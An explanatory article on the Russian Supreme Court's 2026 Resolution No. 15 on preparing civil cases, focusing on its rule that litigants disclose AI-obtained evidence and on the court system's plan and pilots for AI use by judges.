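Under paragraph 65, a judge sitting alone may move a case from the preliminary hearing to the trial on the same day if everyone in the case is present and both sides agree. Third parties don't have to agree. The court continues the same record and doesn't repeat the opening formalities. For Anna's family, that could mean one more trip to court instead of two once the expert report is in.

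If a participant knows about the preliminary hearing and has asked the court to decide the case without them, the Plenum treats that request as consent to start the trial. The judge can proceed even when nobody comes, as long as every participant has received notice and asked for a decision in their absence.

The rules are most likely to surprise an ordinary person when a trial follows a preliminary hearing on the same day. If Vera decides not to fly across the country for a "preliminary" hearing and writes that the court can proceed without her, the court may annul the will that afternoon. The ruling that sets the hearing has to warn her about this, and receiving it counts as notice of both the hearing and the trial (paragraph 57). She would do better to ask to attend by web conference before the deadline in the ruling.

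If the case doesn't go straight to trial, the judge sets a date once the parties have produced enough evidence and the court has dealt with their outstanding requests. In an emergency, paragraph 64 allows the judge to finish preparation on the day the court accepts the claim, if the preparatory tasks are complete and the parties declare themselves ready.

### What is new since 2008

Much of what looks new in Resolution No. 15 comes from changes that parliament made to the Code after Resolution No. 11. An English version of the State Duma's *Civil Procedure Code of the Russian Federation* (2002), from February 2012, lists 19 amendments dated after 24 June 2008. Resolution No. 11 was then less than four years old, and it lasted almost 18 years.

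The basic framework predates Resolution No. 15. Ивакин (2017), who taught civil procedure at Moscow's Kutafin law university, cited the first paragraph of Resolution No. 11 on the preparatory actions in Chapter 14 of the Code. Resolution No. 15 also refers judges to Chapter 14 for the actions they can take, so a judge who learned the job in 2008 would recognise the general shape of Anna's case.

The citations in the new text help to distinguish parliament's changes from the Plenum's own. Where the Plenum cites an article that parliament added after 2008, it is usually explaining a change that judges already had to apply. In six other paragraphs, it does more than repeat the statute, citing Part 4 of Article 1 of the Code, which lets a court fill a gap with the rule for a similar situation.

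| Subject | Paragraphs | Source of the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Simplified proceedings, which have no preliminary hearing | 2, 13, 55 | Parliament added them to the Code in 2016 |
| Judicial conciliators | 14, 24, 25 | Parliament added them in 2019 |
| Group claims | 38–40, 62 | Parliament added the present chapter in 2019 |
| Taking part by web conference | 17, 22, 57 | Parliament added it at the end of 2021 |
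| A lawyer for a third party whose address is unknown | 35 | The Plenum extends the rule for missing defendants |
| A new time limit after replacing a wrong defendant | 30 | The Plenum extends the rule for a plaintiff who changes the claim |
| Looking up information in databases | 45 | The Plenum draws on the code for administrative cases |
| Breaks in a preliminary hearing | 59 | The Plenum draws partly on the same code |

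The last two borrowings can't come from the original Resolution No. 11, because the code for administrative cases dates from 2015. Of the changes in the table, paragraph 45 is probably the most important for ordinary litigants. The 2019 rules on conciliation and group claims may matter more in the end, but courts would have had to apply them even without Resolution No. 15.

The Code has no article for some other rules, such as treating a request to decide the case in one's absence as consent to an immediate trial. The Plenum derived these rules from the Code's purpose or took them from court practice, so a rule that is new to the guidance may already be familiar to courts.

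The resolution covers appeal courts in less detail. *Selected Issues of Preparing Civil Cases for Trial in the Appellate Court* argues that the law doesn't sufficiently regulate how these courts prepare cases, and considers whether they could use that stage to correct a lower court's mistakes, such as leaving out a prosecutor who should have taken part. Under the resolution, appeal courts apply the ordinary preparation rules when they need to (paragraph 6), and where several judges hear the appeal, the one who reports on the case prepares it alone (paragraph 16). The resolution gives appeal judges little guidance on how much preparation to do.

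The Plenum also updated the guidance for civil cases later than for the two kinds of cases it dealt with in 2024. Resolution No. 12 of 4 June 2024 replaced a 2006 resolution of the old Supreme Arbitration Court, and Resolution No. 41 of 17 December 2024 covered administrative cases. District judges hear both civil and administrative cases, so for about a year and a half many of them used recent guidance for administrative cases and guidance from 2008 for civil ones.

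## What must litigants tell the court about their own use of AI?

Resolution No. 15 mentions AI in only one sentence, in paragraph 42. It requires anyone in a case who has given the court "information about facts obtained using artificial intelligence technologies" (the Supreme Court's English translation) to tell the court that AI was used. For example, if Anna files an AI transcript of a phone call with her father, she has to tell the judge that AI made it.

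The sentence on AI disclosure comes right after the rule that a court may use only the kinds of evidence listed in the law, such as witness testimony, documents, recordings and expert opinions. The Plenum cites Article 55 of the Civil Procedure Code for that rule and for the rule after the AI sentence, but cites nothing for the AI sentence. This is a weak point, since the Plenum can explain statutes but can't write them. The most likely basis is the general duty to act in good faith, which paragraph 41 applies to submitting evidence. A litigant could argue that no statute requires the disclosure, but few district judges would want to depart from a plenum resolution on this point.

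The rule was probably already in the April draft. Paragraph 42 was not among the three that the Russian Supreme Court's July bulletin marked for more work, and the bulletin would likely have mentioned a new duty for litigants if the judges had added it later. But the bulletin prints only the adopted text, and the drafters could have added one sentence in May without anyone recording it.

The duty applies only in cases under the Civil Procedure Code, so it does not apply in the arbitration courts, which follow Resolution No. 12 of 2024.

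### Who has to tell the court?

The duty to disclose falls on "persons participating in the case", a technical term that covers the parties, third parties, the prosecutor, and state or local bodies that take part. A guardianship authority that used AI to establish facts for its opinion on a child would therefore have to disclose this.

This group doesn't include experts, witnesses or translators, whom paragraph 10 lists separately as people who assist the court. If the psychiatrist who examines Pavel's medical records has AI summarise them first, paragraph 42 doesn't require the psychiatrist to tell anyone. The Code does require experts to describe their examination in detail, so the psychiatrist might mention the AI there, but could easily consider a summary too minor to include. This gap matters because the expert's opinion may decide the case.

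Lawyers are also a separate group from litigants. The duty to tell the court about AI use is Anna's, and her lawyer would presumably carry it out for her, but she may not know that the lawyer used AI.

The sentence doesn't specify whose use of AI counts. Suppose Anna files a discharge summary written by a clinic's AI software. Under a literal reading, she has submitted facts obtained with AI, although she didn't use it herself and probably can't tell that the clinic did. A sensible judge would require her to disclose only what she knows, but the Plenum doesn't set that limit.

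She has to tell the court, but the sentence doesn't require her to tell Boris. He will usually find out anyway, because he can read the case file. The notice has no set form or deadline, so a line in the list of attachments would probably be enough.

### What counts as information about facts?

The phrase is close to the Code's definition of evidence. Article 55 defines evidence as information about facts, obtained as the law prescribes, from which the court establishes what happened. The sentence about AI use therefore seems to concern evidence, and its place in the resolution supports this reading.

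Legal argument then falls outside the rule. If a chatbot finds an article of the Civil Code for Anna, or writes two pages on why the article helps her, she hasn't submitted information about facts. The judge has to find the right law anyway, and can check a citation without knowing where it came from. Facts are harder to check. A judge in Tver has no independent way to know what Pavel said on the phone in March, so it helps to know how the transcript was made.

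In the Russian text, the word for "obtained" agrees grammatically with "facts", not "information", which the English doesn't show. Read very strictly, the rule would cover only facts that someone learned through AI. It wouldn't cover a fact that Anna already knew if AI only tidied up the evidence for it. The drafters probably didn't intend this distinction, but a lawyer could use it to defend a client who didn't disclose using AI.

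The Plenum doesn't define AI technologies. The term clearly covers chatbots, but it may also cover phone cameras that automatically sharpen every picture, and most people wouldn't think to report using one.

### A transcript, a photograph and a claim

Suppose Anna recorded a call with Pavel on the evening he signed the will, and a program transcribed it. If she files the transcript, she must tell the court that AI produced it, but she can file the recording without such a notice. Speech recognition makes small mistakes that are easy to miss. If the program drops the "not" from "I did not understand what they gave me", the transcript supports Boris. A judge who knows that a program wrote the transcript can check that passage against the recording. If Anna files only the transcript, the judge can ask her for the recording, and if she refuses, the court may rely on Boris's account instead.

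Anna's photograph is a harder case. It is a blurred picture of her father's bedside table, with a box of pills on it. She runs it through an AI program, and the label now shows the name of a dementia drug. Some programs only brighten what the camera recorded, but others fill in missing detail with whatever is likely to be there, so the letters on the box may never have been in the original picture. Anna has to disclose that she used the program, because the name of the drug came from it. If she had only made the picture brighter, a court could reasonably decide either way on whether she had to disclose that. The safest course is to file the original as well and explain what she did to it.

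Lastly, suppose Anna types her story into a chatbot, which writes the claim. The facts are hers, so paragraph 42 doesn't appear to require any notice, even if the chatbot wrote every sentence. But chatbots also add details. If the claim states that Pavel had been confused since January, and Anna never gave a month, that is a fact obtained with AI. She can disclose it only if she notices it, and then she would presumably remove it. The rule therefore does little about invented facts that the litigant has missed.

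Courts may soon help litigants write claims with AI. Российская газета reported in October that under the Concept, the Supreme Court's plan for AI in court proceedings, AI is to help citizens write applications and assess their chances. It would be strange to treat a claim as suspect because its author used a service that the courts provided.

### After disclosure, and after silence

Paragraph 42 gives no instructions on what the judge should do with the notice, so the judge has to apply the ordinary rules. AI evidence isn't automatically inadmissible, and disclosing the use of AI doesn't make the evidence reliable.

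Under those rules, the judge first asks whether the fact matters to the case and whether this piece of evidence can prove or disprove it. If the evidence leaves the question open, the judge can ask for more. Paragraph 43 gives the example of a single piece of indirect evidence that supports only a guess, and the enhanced image of the pill box is much like that. Pavel's prescription would be better evidence. If the dispute is about the image itself, the judge can bring in a specialist or order an expert examination, but that costs money and takes time.

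This gives litigants a reason to keep quiet. If Anna discloses the enhancement, she invites questions and may have to pay an expert, but there is a good chance nobody will notice if she says nothing. The paragraph also sets no penalty for nondisclosure. A judge who does find out has a few options, but none fits very well.

One option would be to exclude the evidence. Under the next sentence of paragraph 42, evidence obtained in breach of the law has no legal force. But Anna obtained her photograph lawfully and broke the rule only when she filed it without a notice. To exclude it, a judge would have to stretch "obtained" to cover how she submitted it.

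The judge could also treat her silence as bad faith. That would fit the general direction of the resolution, which the bulletin's account of the April session presents as encouraging courts to stop abuse of rights and dishonest conduct. But the financial penalties in paragraph 20 are mainly for people who obstruct or delay a case, and a missing notice may do neither.

The most likely consequence is that the judge stops trusting Anna. Russian judges decide for themselves how much weight to give evidence, and a hidden alteration to one photograph could make the judge doubt everything else she filed. She could lose the case as a result, but that depends on the judge, so other litigants have little idea what to expect.

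Some courts have apparently begun to ask for more than the resolution requires. In November, Life.ru's *Российские суды начали требовать отчёты об использовании нейросетей* (2026) reported that courts were asking for detailed information about the use of AI in procedural documents. Plaintiffs and defendants may have to confirm that they used AI and specify which materials it created. The report relies on Baza, a Telegram news channel, so it is weak evidence of how common these requests are.

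If it is true, a court could ask Anna about her claim as well as her evidence. Judges can probably do this in the ruling on preparation, since the list of preparatory steps is open under paragraph 17. A direct question also makes silence riskier, because Anna would have to ignore a judge's order or give a false answer, which is much worse than overlooking one sentence in a 68-paragraph document.

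### Chatbot answers as evidence

Some litigants may go further and file a chatbot's answer as evidence. Boris might ask one whether a man taking a certain drug could still understand a will, get a confident yes, and attach the printout.

Named rulings on such printouts are hard to find. Некрасова reported in November that parties had long used chatbots to prepare their legal positions, and her article for Garant discusses the use of chatbot answers as evidence separately. Dmitry Efimov, deputy head of the Supreme Court's section for analysing court practice, said in June that practice in cases involving AI was still fragmentary, according to Парламентская газета. It is too early to say that Russian courts have settled on either accepting or rejecting such printouts.

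The resolution gives a fair idea of how a court should treat Boris's printout. The law's list of evidence has no category for AI output, so he would have to present it as a written document. He would also have to disclose that he used AI, though that is obvious here. The judge would then consider what the printout can prove. It proves only that a chatbot gave a certain answer, which nobody disputes. The chatbot never examined Pavel and may never have seen his records, so its answer proves nothing about him.

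The psychiatrist's opinion would carry much more weight than the chatbot printout. Unlike a chatbot, a court expert is criminally liable for a knowingly false opinion. The expert can also be questioned at the hearing, and the chatbot might give a different answer if asked again. Boris could still use the printout to prepare questions for the psychiatrist.

A chatbot's answer could be relevant in other disputes. If someone sues a company because its chatbot promised a refund, the case is about that promise, and a screenshot of it is ordinary written evidence. A judge who rejected all chatbot output would get that case wrong.

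### The explanation that AI invented

In September 2026 the Supreme Court learned that a party's representative had relied on a false citation, a court explanation that AI had generated. The court responded by advising lawyers to check their documents after using AI, as Ведомости reported in *Верховный суд рекомендовал адвокатам проверять документы после использования ИИ* (2026).

An invented Supreme Court explanation is worse than most false citations. Paragraph 9 directs judges to follow the legal positions of the Plenum and the Presidium, including those in the Presidium's practice reviews, so an invented position could settle a case if the judge believed it. An invented resolution is also fairly easy to catch, because the court numbers and publishes its plenum resolutions, and a clerk could look one up in a few minutes. A false quotation attributed to a real resolution would take longer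 to catch, because someone would have to read the paragraph.

Paragraph 42 would not have helped much here. The explanation was a statement about the law, so on the natural reading the representative had no duty to disclose how it came about, and disclosure would not have made it true. The court advised checking, which is a separate duty and better suited to this problem.

Courts in other countries have also focused on checking. In the United States, the Tenth Circuit federal appeals court approved rules requiring lawyers to verify court documents prepared with AI, РАПСИ reported on 24 November. According to Ukrainian Judiciary's *Submission of procedural documents citing non-existent Supreme Court resolutions and legal positions* (2026), the Administrative Cassation Court within Ukraine's Supreme Court concluded in January that citing non-existent rulings, probably AI-generated, shows bad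 faith in using procedural rights. The court also expects parties to keep professional human oversight over AI.

The practical advantage of the Ukrainian approach is that the judge only has to check whether the ruling exists, not prove that anyone used AI. Its weakness is that it treats carelessness as bad faith, which is harsh on a pensioner who trusted a chatbot. The Russian court addressed its advice to lawyers, who have less excuse for such carelessness.

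A judge can look up the law but often can't find out alone how someone made a photograph or a transcript, so it makes sense to require disclosure of AI use for evidence and checking for citations. Russia now has a rule on disclosure, in a plenum resolution, but only advice on checking citations.

### The national review

On 27 May 2026, six days after the Plenum adopted Resolution No. 15, the Supreme Court announced its first nationwide review of cases involving AI, ordered by Chief Justice Krasnov. The review covers civil, criminal and all other proceedings, and starts by counting how often AI is the subject of a dispute or an offence.

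Most of the resolution's questions have little to do with evidence. The Moscow Times lists liability for damage, copyright claims over the training of AI models, chatbot scams and online impersonation. Other parts cover defamation with AI-generated content and government decisions that officials based on AI recommendations. In damages cases, it is often hard to determine whom to sue, since the developer, owner and user of a system may all be different people.

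Two questions in the Supreme Court's planned review of case law relate directly to paragraph 42. The law firm KKMP's *The Supreme Court will compile a summary of case law* reports that the court wants to know how judges treat AI-generated documents and expert opinions, so the review could fill the gap on experts. The court will also look at appeals by people who claim that the judge used AI to reach the decision.

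The Plenum is supposed to base its explanations on a study of practice, so it is a little strange that it adopted a rule on AI evidence a week before asking how courts handle such evidence. But the rule is very modest. It only requires litigants to tell the court about their use of AI, and their answers will make AI evidence easier for courts to count.

Efimov gave a first account on 19 June, at a meeting attached to the Federation Council, but had no totals yet. He cited a drug case in which the accused denied acting as part of an organised group, which generally carries a heavier sentence, on the grounds that AI could have replaced its other members. Efimov said the review should establish how many such cases there have been and what they were about, and find conflicts in the law on which courts need guidance.

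The court set no public deadline and does not appear to have published any results by early December 2026. Until it does, paragraph 42 is the Plenum's main guidance on AI evidence in civil cases, and judges have to work out the rest themselves.

### Why only litigants?

Paragraph 42 does not require judges to disclose their own use of AI to Anna and Boris. Under this rule, a judge could have AI summarise the case file without telling either of them.

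There are decent reasons for the difference. Anna wants to win, so she has a motive to improve her evidence, a motive a judge shouldn't have. The judge also has to give reasons in a written decision, which the losing side can challenge on appeal whether a person or an AI drafted it. A resolution about preparing cases is also not the obvious place for rules on the courts' own software, which the Supreme Court addressed separately in the Concept.

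A weaker argument is that the courts' AI will be more reliable. РАПСИ introduced Judge Kunev's October speech by saying that AI in court work will not hallucinate. Even if Kunev's restriction to official sources prevents invented rulings, a model can still leave the most important page out of a summary. Courts that trusted their tools would also lose little by disclosing them.

One argument against the difference is that litigants have to guess whether a judge used AI if the judge doesn't disclose it. In the national review, some litigants already complain in their appeals that a judge used AI. They waste an appeal if they guess wrong, and litigants who never suspect AI was used can't complain about it. An appeal court sees the judge's reasons, but these may look sound even if an AI summary omitted Vera's letter and the judge never read the original.

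Paragraph 45 of the resolution is also a model for a rule on judges' use of AI. It requires the court to tell the parties about anything the judge looks up in a database, and the Plenum evidently didn't think this would damage the court's authority or take too much time. The same could apply when AI summarises evidence for a judge, with the summary placed in the file for both sides to correct.

The argument is weaker for legal research, since anyone can check the law that a judgment cites. But where AI handles the facts, the reason for requiring openness from Anna applies equally to the judge, because in both cases someone else has to rely on a text without having seen how AI produced it. The Supreme Court's position is also a little awkward, because it asked litigants for this openness in a document it prepared with the help of an AI tool it has not named.

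## How widely do Russian courts use AI, and under what plan?

By autumn 2026 the Supreme Court was extending its AI pilots to 21 regions, and it planned to give every Russian court access by the second quarter of 2027. Chief Justice Krasnov approved the plan, the Concept, on 3 September 2026 by Order No. 59-П. The Plenum had adopted Resolution No. 15 more than three months earlier, so the resolution's drafters used AI before the court had a general plan for it.

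### AI in the courts in 2025

Viktor Momotov's May 2025 figure of 35 per cent is a share of courts, not of judges or cases. *Треть судов в России уже начала внедрять системы искусственного интеллекта в работу* (2025) says these courts had begun to introduce AI, with those in Moscow and the surrounding region using it most. A court that had just begun testing speech recognition could presumably count the same as one whose judges used AI every day. The Council of Judges' presidium had set up a working group on AI only in April, and its first task was an analytical report. Momotov accepted AI only as technical help, which could prepare materials but not make the decision.

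People also use the term "AI" loosely. Российская газета credits Moscow's justices of the peace with the best results so far and lists their tools by year. They got audio and video recording of hearings in 2019, a system for tracking fines in 2020, a tool for assembling court documents in 2021 and a voice assistant in 2023. In 2024 they got a program that drafts documents in administrative cases and puts people's names in the right grammatical case. Russian names change their endings depending on their role in the sentence, so a template that ignores this often gets them wrong. These tools are useful, but tracking fines doesn't require AI, and an ordinary template can do much of the rest.

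Courts in Vologda have used AI to draft court orders, which is a sensible place to start because one order looks almost the same as the next. If a heating company claims three months of unpaid bills, the order needs the debtor's name and address, the sum, the period and the right articles of law. In his report of February 2026, Krasnov complained that numerous errors in court orders were one reason why they went unenforced. AI could help by copying the details correctly, but if it copied them wrongly, it would repeat the error much faster than a clerk could.

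In Krasnodar, a higher court upheld a ruling that appeared to be AI-written. Style is weak evidence of whether AI wrote a ruling, because Russian judgments are full of stock phrases. If AI did write it, the judge was probably using a tool they chose themselves, since Krasnodar Krai joined the Supreme Court's pilots only in the second stage.

Southern Federal University, in Rostov-on-Don, has built a model for the preparation stage, a harder task than filling in a court order. In Anna's case, a useful model would have to detect that Pavel's will names three heirs while her claim names only one.

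### Too many cases and too few judges

The courts' main argument for AI is that judges have too much work. According to Krasnov's February report, each justice of the peace who is actually working handles 490 cases a month on average. With 21 working days in a month, that comes to:

490 cases ÷ 21 days ≈ 23 cases a day

In an eight-hour day, this leaves about 20 minutes per case for reading the file, holding any hearing and writing the decision. Many of the cases are court orders, which need no hearing, so a disputed case gets more than 20 minutes, though the judge has to take the extra time from other work.

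Justices of the peace also handle most of the country's cases. They dealt with more than 27 million in a year, Российская газета reported, compared with Krasnov's figure of 34 million for all courts. The newspaper describes an "assembly-line" style of justice in several regions, where deadlines and performance figures have become more important than examining the case properly. Krasnov told judges in February that a formal approach to high-volume categories of cases is often a direct result of overload.

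At the start of 2026, more than 3,500 posts for federal judges and justices of the peace were vacant, and some courts also lack staff. Krasnov wants judges' assistants to take on secretaries' duties where a court is short of people, and wants to lower the basic qualifications for secretaries. The shortages make automatic transcription more attractive. Lower qualifications would also make its quality more important, because a less qualified secretary may be worse at correcting a bad transcript.

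AI is only one possible way to reduce judges' workload, and other changes have already had a large effect. In 2025 the number of civil cases fell by almost 23 per cent, or 6.8 million, and administrative cases fell by 33 per cent, or 1.7 million. Krasnov attributed part of the decline to a new procedure, in force since November 2025, for collecting individuals' tax debts without going to court. Keeping undisputed debts out of court saves judges more work than using AI on those cases would, because judges no longer have to handle them at all.

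AI can't fill the empty judgeships either, since the court insists that only judges may decide cases. At most, it can help the existing judges and their staff do more work or work more carefully. Krasnov says he wants more careful work, but a judge with a long queue of cases may well use AI to get through more of them.

### What changed under Krasnov

Igor Krasnov, a former Prosecutor General, became chief justice in autumn 2025. Within a month, he announced that the courts would move to using AI, as Nekrasova recalls in her article for Garant. Before Krasnov made AI a Supreme Court project, individual courts and regions had mostly decided for themselves how to use it, while the Council of Judges studied the results.

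In the February report he told the judges, with President Putin present, that new technology was a way to make courts easier to use and improve their work, not an end in itself. He instructed the Supreme Court's staff and the Judicial Department, which handles court administration, to study the available technology and draw up a plan in stages. People already file electronically in large numbers, with over 12.5 million submissions to the federal courts of general jurisdiction and over 17.5 million to the arbitration courts in 2025.

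The court also set up a centre for AI, headed by Judge Denis Kunev. Its job is to assess how courts use AI, weigh the risks and deal with developers, according to *Судьям помогут нейросети* (Тюлюбаева, 2026). Kunev previously ran the information and analysis department of the Prosecutor General's Office, according to *Более 95% судей в России будут использовать ИИ как инструмент для работы* (Ананьева, 2026).

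Parliament had left the court wide discretion over how to use AI. Russia's framework law on AI took effect on 1 September 2026, two days before Krasnov approved the Concept. According to the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice, the law sets general principles and leaves particular fields to later regulation. For criminal proceedings, the institute found only scattered general laws on matters such as procedure, data protection and cybersecurity.

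It also found no compulsory or systematic training in AI. The Supreme Court has started to address this, at least for senior judges. On 28 October, Krasnov, other Supreme Court judges and the heads of some lower courts attended a session at the corporate university of Sberbank, Russia's largest bank. The bank's chief executive, Herman Gref, spoke, and its experts described how governments use AI agents. Participants could then try AI products on work tasks, according to Верховный суд РФ. Krasnov told them that a judge could no longer be an "active arbiter" without a professional command of digital tools. Training every district judge would take far more than one session, and district judges will have to check the drafts.

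### The pilots in 21 regions

In June 2026 Krasnov told a meeting in Belarus that ten regions were trying out Russian-made programs. РАПСИ reported that the programs were for transcribing recordings of hearings, helping judges analyse case files quickly, and checking draft decisions against the Supreme Court's legal positions. By early October a second stage was starting, with eleven more regions.

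| Stage | Regions |
|---|---|
| First | St Petersburg, Karelia, and the Amur, Belgorod, Irkutsk, Leningrad, Moscow, Tambov, Ulyanovsk and Vologda regions |
| Added in the second | Altai Krai, Chuvashia, Dagestan, Krasnodar Krai, Udmurtia, the Ivanovo, Kemerovo, Orenburg and Tyumen regions, and Crimea and Sevastopol, which Russia annexed from Ukraine in 2014 |

The 21 regions are about a quarter of the 89 that Russia claims. We can't tell from this how many judges use the programs, because a region could take part with only a few of its courts. The list above leaves out the city of Moscow, although Krasnov named it among the pilot regions later that month. Верпета (2026), in *Проработка моделей ИИ идет в судах уже более 20 регионов РФ*, quotes him as saying "more than 20" regions, so the city may be in addition to the 21. Tver is on neither list, so Anna's judge would probably still be working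 without these tools.

Transcription is the most advanced part of the pilots. Courts already record their hearings, and secretaries spend hours turning the recordings into written records. The new programs use speech recognition to draft these records, which the secretaries then correct. By October the programs had transcribed more than 6,900 hours of audio in the first ten regions.

This shows that the programs can process a lot of audio, but not that they transcribe it accurately. The court has published no error rate and no measurement of the time saved. In a speech that РАПСИ reported in October, Kunev predicted that work which now takes hours would take minutes, but he seems to have counted only the time needed to produce the draft.

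Suppose a secretary needs six hours to write up a long hearing. AI produces a draft in ten minutes, and the secretary spends three hours checking it against the recording. This saves a little under half the time, which is well worth having but far less than cutting hours to minutes. If the secretary skips the check, the saving looks enormous, but any error in the draft, such as a missing "not", goes into the official record. A useful test would compare the total time for each hearing with and without AI, and count the mistakes left in the finished record.

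Audio quality probably varies a lot too. A trained lawyer speaking into a microphone is much easier to transcribe than relatives interrupting one another in a courtroom. An average over all 21 regions wouldn't show this difference, so results for each type of hearing would be more useful.

### Four language models, then five

On 5 September Krasnov told the chief justices of the BRICS countries that several Russian regions were testing four large language models. Developers had trained them on the Supreme Court's legal positions and on recent court practice. On 29 September he told Azerbaijan's prosecutor general that the Supreme Court was using five models, РАПСИ reported. Krasnov did not name any of the models. The court may have added one in the three weeks between the two statements, or it may be using a different set from the regions.

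Sberbank is an obvious candidate to have supplied the courts with a language model, since it has its own, GigaChat, and hosted the October session. But the court has not announced that it uses GigaChat, and judges could try a product at a training day without adopting it. If the courts did use the bank's model, its borrowers might question their impartiality, because Sberbank regularly sues people in those courts.

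A model trained on the Supreme Court's positions is hard to keep current because the positions change. A model that learned civil procedure from Resolution No. 11 would have to unlearn it after 21 May 2026. Developers can't simply delete one document from a trained model, so it might keep mixing old guidance with new for some time. With retrieval-augmented generation, the court only has to replace the old resolution with the new one in the collection the model searches.

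The Concept appears to use retrieval-augmented generation. CNews (2026) lists the term among the keywords for its article on the Concept, *Через три года готовить судебные акты в российских судах будет ИИ*, although a keyword doesn't show how the system would work. Kunev's demand that the AI rely on official sources also suggests this method, since that is much easier when the system retrieves actual documents than when it relies only on its training.

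Training and retrieval can also be combined. A model trained on legal texts may be better at interpreting a question about inheritance, and a database can then supply the current rule. The courts would still need to keep the database up to date. If nobody removed Resolution No. 11, the system would find both it and its replacement.

### What the Concept allows AI to do

The Concept is a long, fairly general document that sets out aims, principles and areas of work. CNews reported that it covers a case from first filing to enforcement of the judgment, including review by higher courts. Kunev's October speech, which РАПСИ covered in two articles, gives the clearest picture of the intended uses.

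| Part of the work | What AI would do | What people would still do |
|---|---|---|
| Filing a claim | Check the documents, the fee and the choice of court | The applicant corrects the claim |
| Reading a large case file | Summarise the arguments and point out contradictions | The judge decides whether a contradiction matters |
| Recording a hearing | Draft the written record | The secretary finishes it |
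| Legal research | Find statutes, Supreme Court guidance and similar cases | The judge decides which law applies |
| Sentencing | Provide information on punishments in similar cases | The judge assesses the offence and the offender |
| Writing a decision | Draft all or part of it, check its logic and fix technical errors | The judge checks the content and takes the decision |

The filing service would help people like Anna most directly. It would prompt her while she prepared her claim, so she could fix a mistake before the court returned the papers. Kunev gives the example of a claim for money that lacks proof that the claimant first sent the other side a demand for payment. The service could point out the missing proof, check the court fee and suggest that the applicant confirm she has chosen the right court.

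These are all formal defects, and most are clear-cut. The prompts would take over a small part of what judges now do during preparation, such as checking whether the case is in the right court. Whether Anna should have sued Vera and Gleb as well as Boris is a much harder question, and nothing in Kunev's examples suggests that the service would flag it. Some applicants might assume that a claim with no warnings has no problems.

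For a large case, the AI would summarise each side's arguments and look for contradictions, and it would have to cite the document and passage for each contradiction. If a contract gave one delivery date and a later letter gave another, the system would show the judge both. Kunev stressed that only the judge can decide what the difference means, after examining the evidence. Requiring citations is a good idea because a judge can check two sentences in a minute but might need a day to find them in a 5,000-page file.

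The plan is more delicate in criminal cases, where the system would give judges reference material on sentencing, including practice in similar cases. Kunev told the audience in Kazan that this would be only an opinion about the permissible range of punishment, not an instruction. He argued that courts often giving a certain sentence does not justify giving it to a particular person. He is right, but a judge who sees that most similar offenders got three years may still find that sentence the easiest to defend on appeal.

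### The rule that a human decides

The Concept's central principle is that AI is "a tool to help the judge, not a replacement", and that a human always makes the final decision. Kunev, who wants this rule read strictly, added that the judge assesses the circumstances, applies the law and is fully responsible for the text of the decision.

Krasnov told the BRICS meeting that a person must assess the evidence as well as decide the final verdict. But the Concept, as Ананьева summarises it, expects AI to analyse evidence and find contradictions in case materials. So the courts need to distinguish analysing evidence, which AI may do, from assessing it.

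Analysing evidence is easy to distinguish from assessing it in extreme cases. If Anna files a doctor's letter dated 3 March and the clinic's record gives 5 March, a program that reports the difference is plainly analysing, while one that tells the judge to disregard the letter is assessing. Cases in between are harder. If the doctor's letter has two paragraphs on Pavel's confusion and one sentence saying that he had good days, an AI summary that mentions only the confusion makes no recommendation, but it still determines which part of the evidence the judge sees first.

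Krasnov also invited the BRICS countries to work out common ethical rules for AI in courts. He proposed three main principles: judicial independence, openness about the grounds of a decision, and a ban on leaving the final judgment to an algorithm. The openness principle could matter to litigants in Russia, since the disclosure rule in paragraph 42 of Resolution No. 15 doesn't cover judges. But a judge could follow that principle by setting out every reason in full, without disclosing that AI drafted them.

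### Data and technical safeguards

A court file can contain medical records, bank statements and children's addresses. The closed network, the ban on public clouds and the logging of every exchange, which Kunev described in Kazan, are meant to protect this material. Under the ban, a judge could not paste Pavel's medical history into a chatbot on a phone. If someone reads the logs, the court could find out later who had seen what.

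The Concept also gives priority to Russian technology. This fits with keeping the data in the country, and it means a foreign company can't cut the courts off by withdrawing a service, but it also leaves them with fewer models to choose from. In December 2026 the strongest public models come from American companies, and the best open-weight ones (models that anyone can download and run) come from China. A court can protect its data without using a Russian model by running a downloaded one inside a closed network. How far the priority rule would permit that depends on how the court applies it.

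The Supreme Court has also drawn up a risk matrix that includes hallucinations, Российская газета reported. Such a matrix normally ranks each risk by its likelihood and potential harm. A sensible one would require far more checking for an invented precedent in a murder trial than for a misspelt street name in a court order.

An order of the Chief Justice can direct how courts introduce AI, but it isn't a statute, so it probably doesn't give Anna grounds for an appeal if a judge ignores it. She would have to show that the judge broke a rule in the Civil Procedure Code or got the case wrong.

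### The targets for 2030

The Concept sets several targets, which Ананьева and Российская газета report between them:

| When | Target |
|---|---|
| Second quarter of 2027 | All courts have access to AI services |
| 2030 | More than 95 per cent of judges use them regularly |
| 2030 | AI generates 30 to 50 per cent of draft procedural documents |
| 2030 | Simple cases take 20 to 30 per cent less time |
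| Same programme | The number of overturned decisions and complaints falls by 15 to 20 per cent |

In October, Krasnov was vaguer about the first date, promising all courts access in the "medium term". CNews noted that press reports of the plan give no budget. Without one, it is hard to judge whether the dates are realistic, since the courts will need computers and staff as well as software.

The targets for use are the easiest to meet. If every judge has the service on their computer and the chief justice wants people to use it, 95 per cent is achievable. But a judge who uses it every day only to correct the spelling of names would count as a regular user, so a high figure would be weak evidence of substantial use.

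The target for drafts has larger consequences. An average justice of the peace handles 490 cases a month, so if AI drafted the main document in 30 to 50 per cent of them, the judge would have to check 147 to 245 drafts. The full check that Kunev wants may take two minutes for a standard court order, but in a disputed case the judge would have to go back to the file, which could use up much of the time saved in writing.

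A reduction of 20 to 30 per cent would shorten a simple 60-day case to between 42 and 48 days, which would help somebody waiting for unpaid wages. It may be difficult, though, to tell how much of any improvement came from AI, because cases would also get faster if Parliament moved another large category of debts out of the courts or the Supreme Court filled some of the vacant posts.

The last target has the same problem, but worse. Krasnov reported in February that higher courts overturn or change no more than 5 per cent of decisions. If the number of cases stayed the same, a cut of 15 to 20 per cent would lower that maximum to between 4 and 4.25 per cent. But if the target is for the number of decisions overturned or changed, not their share, the courts could reach it without getting any better, because fewer cases usually mean fewer appeals. Civil cases fell by almost 23 per cent in 2025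 alone.

Another objection to counting reversals is that a decision can survive appeal either because it is right or because the appeal judges used the same AI, trained on the same positions, and saw nothing wrong with it. The court could instead have experienced judges review a random sample of decisions, some with AI drafts and some without, and not tell them which is which. That would cost more, but it would be a better measure of quality than a falling number of complaints.

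### Does the plan cover plenum resolutions?

The Concept is a plan for court proceedings, and the Plenum isn't conducting proceedings when it writes guidance, so on a natural reading the Concept doesn't cover the drafting of plenum resolutions. Neither Kunev nor Krasnov has described any rule in the Concept about who may use AI on a draft resolution or how drafters should check the results.

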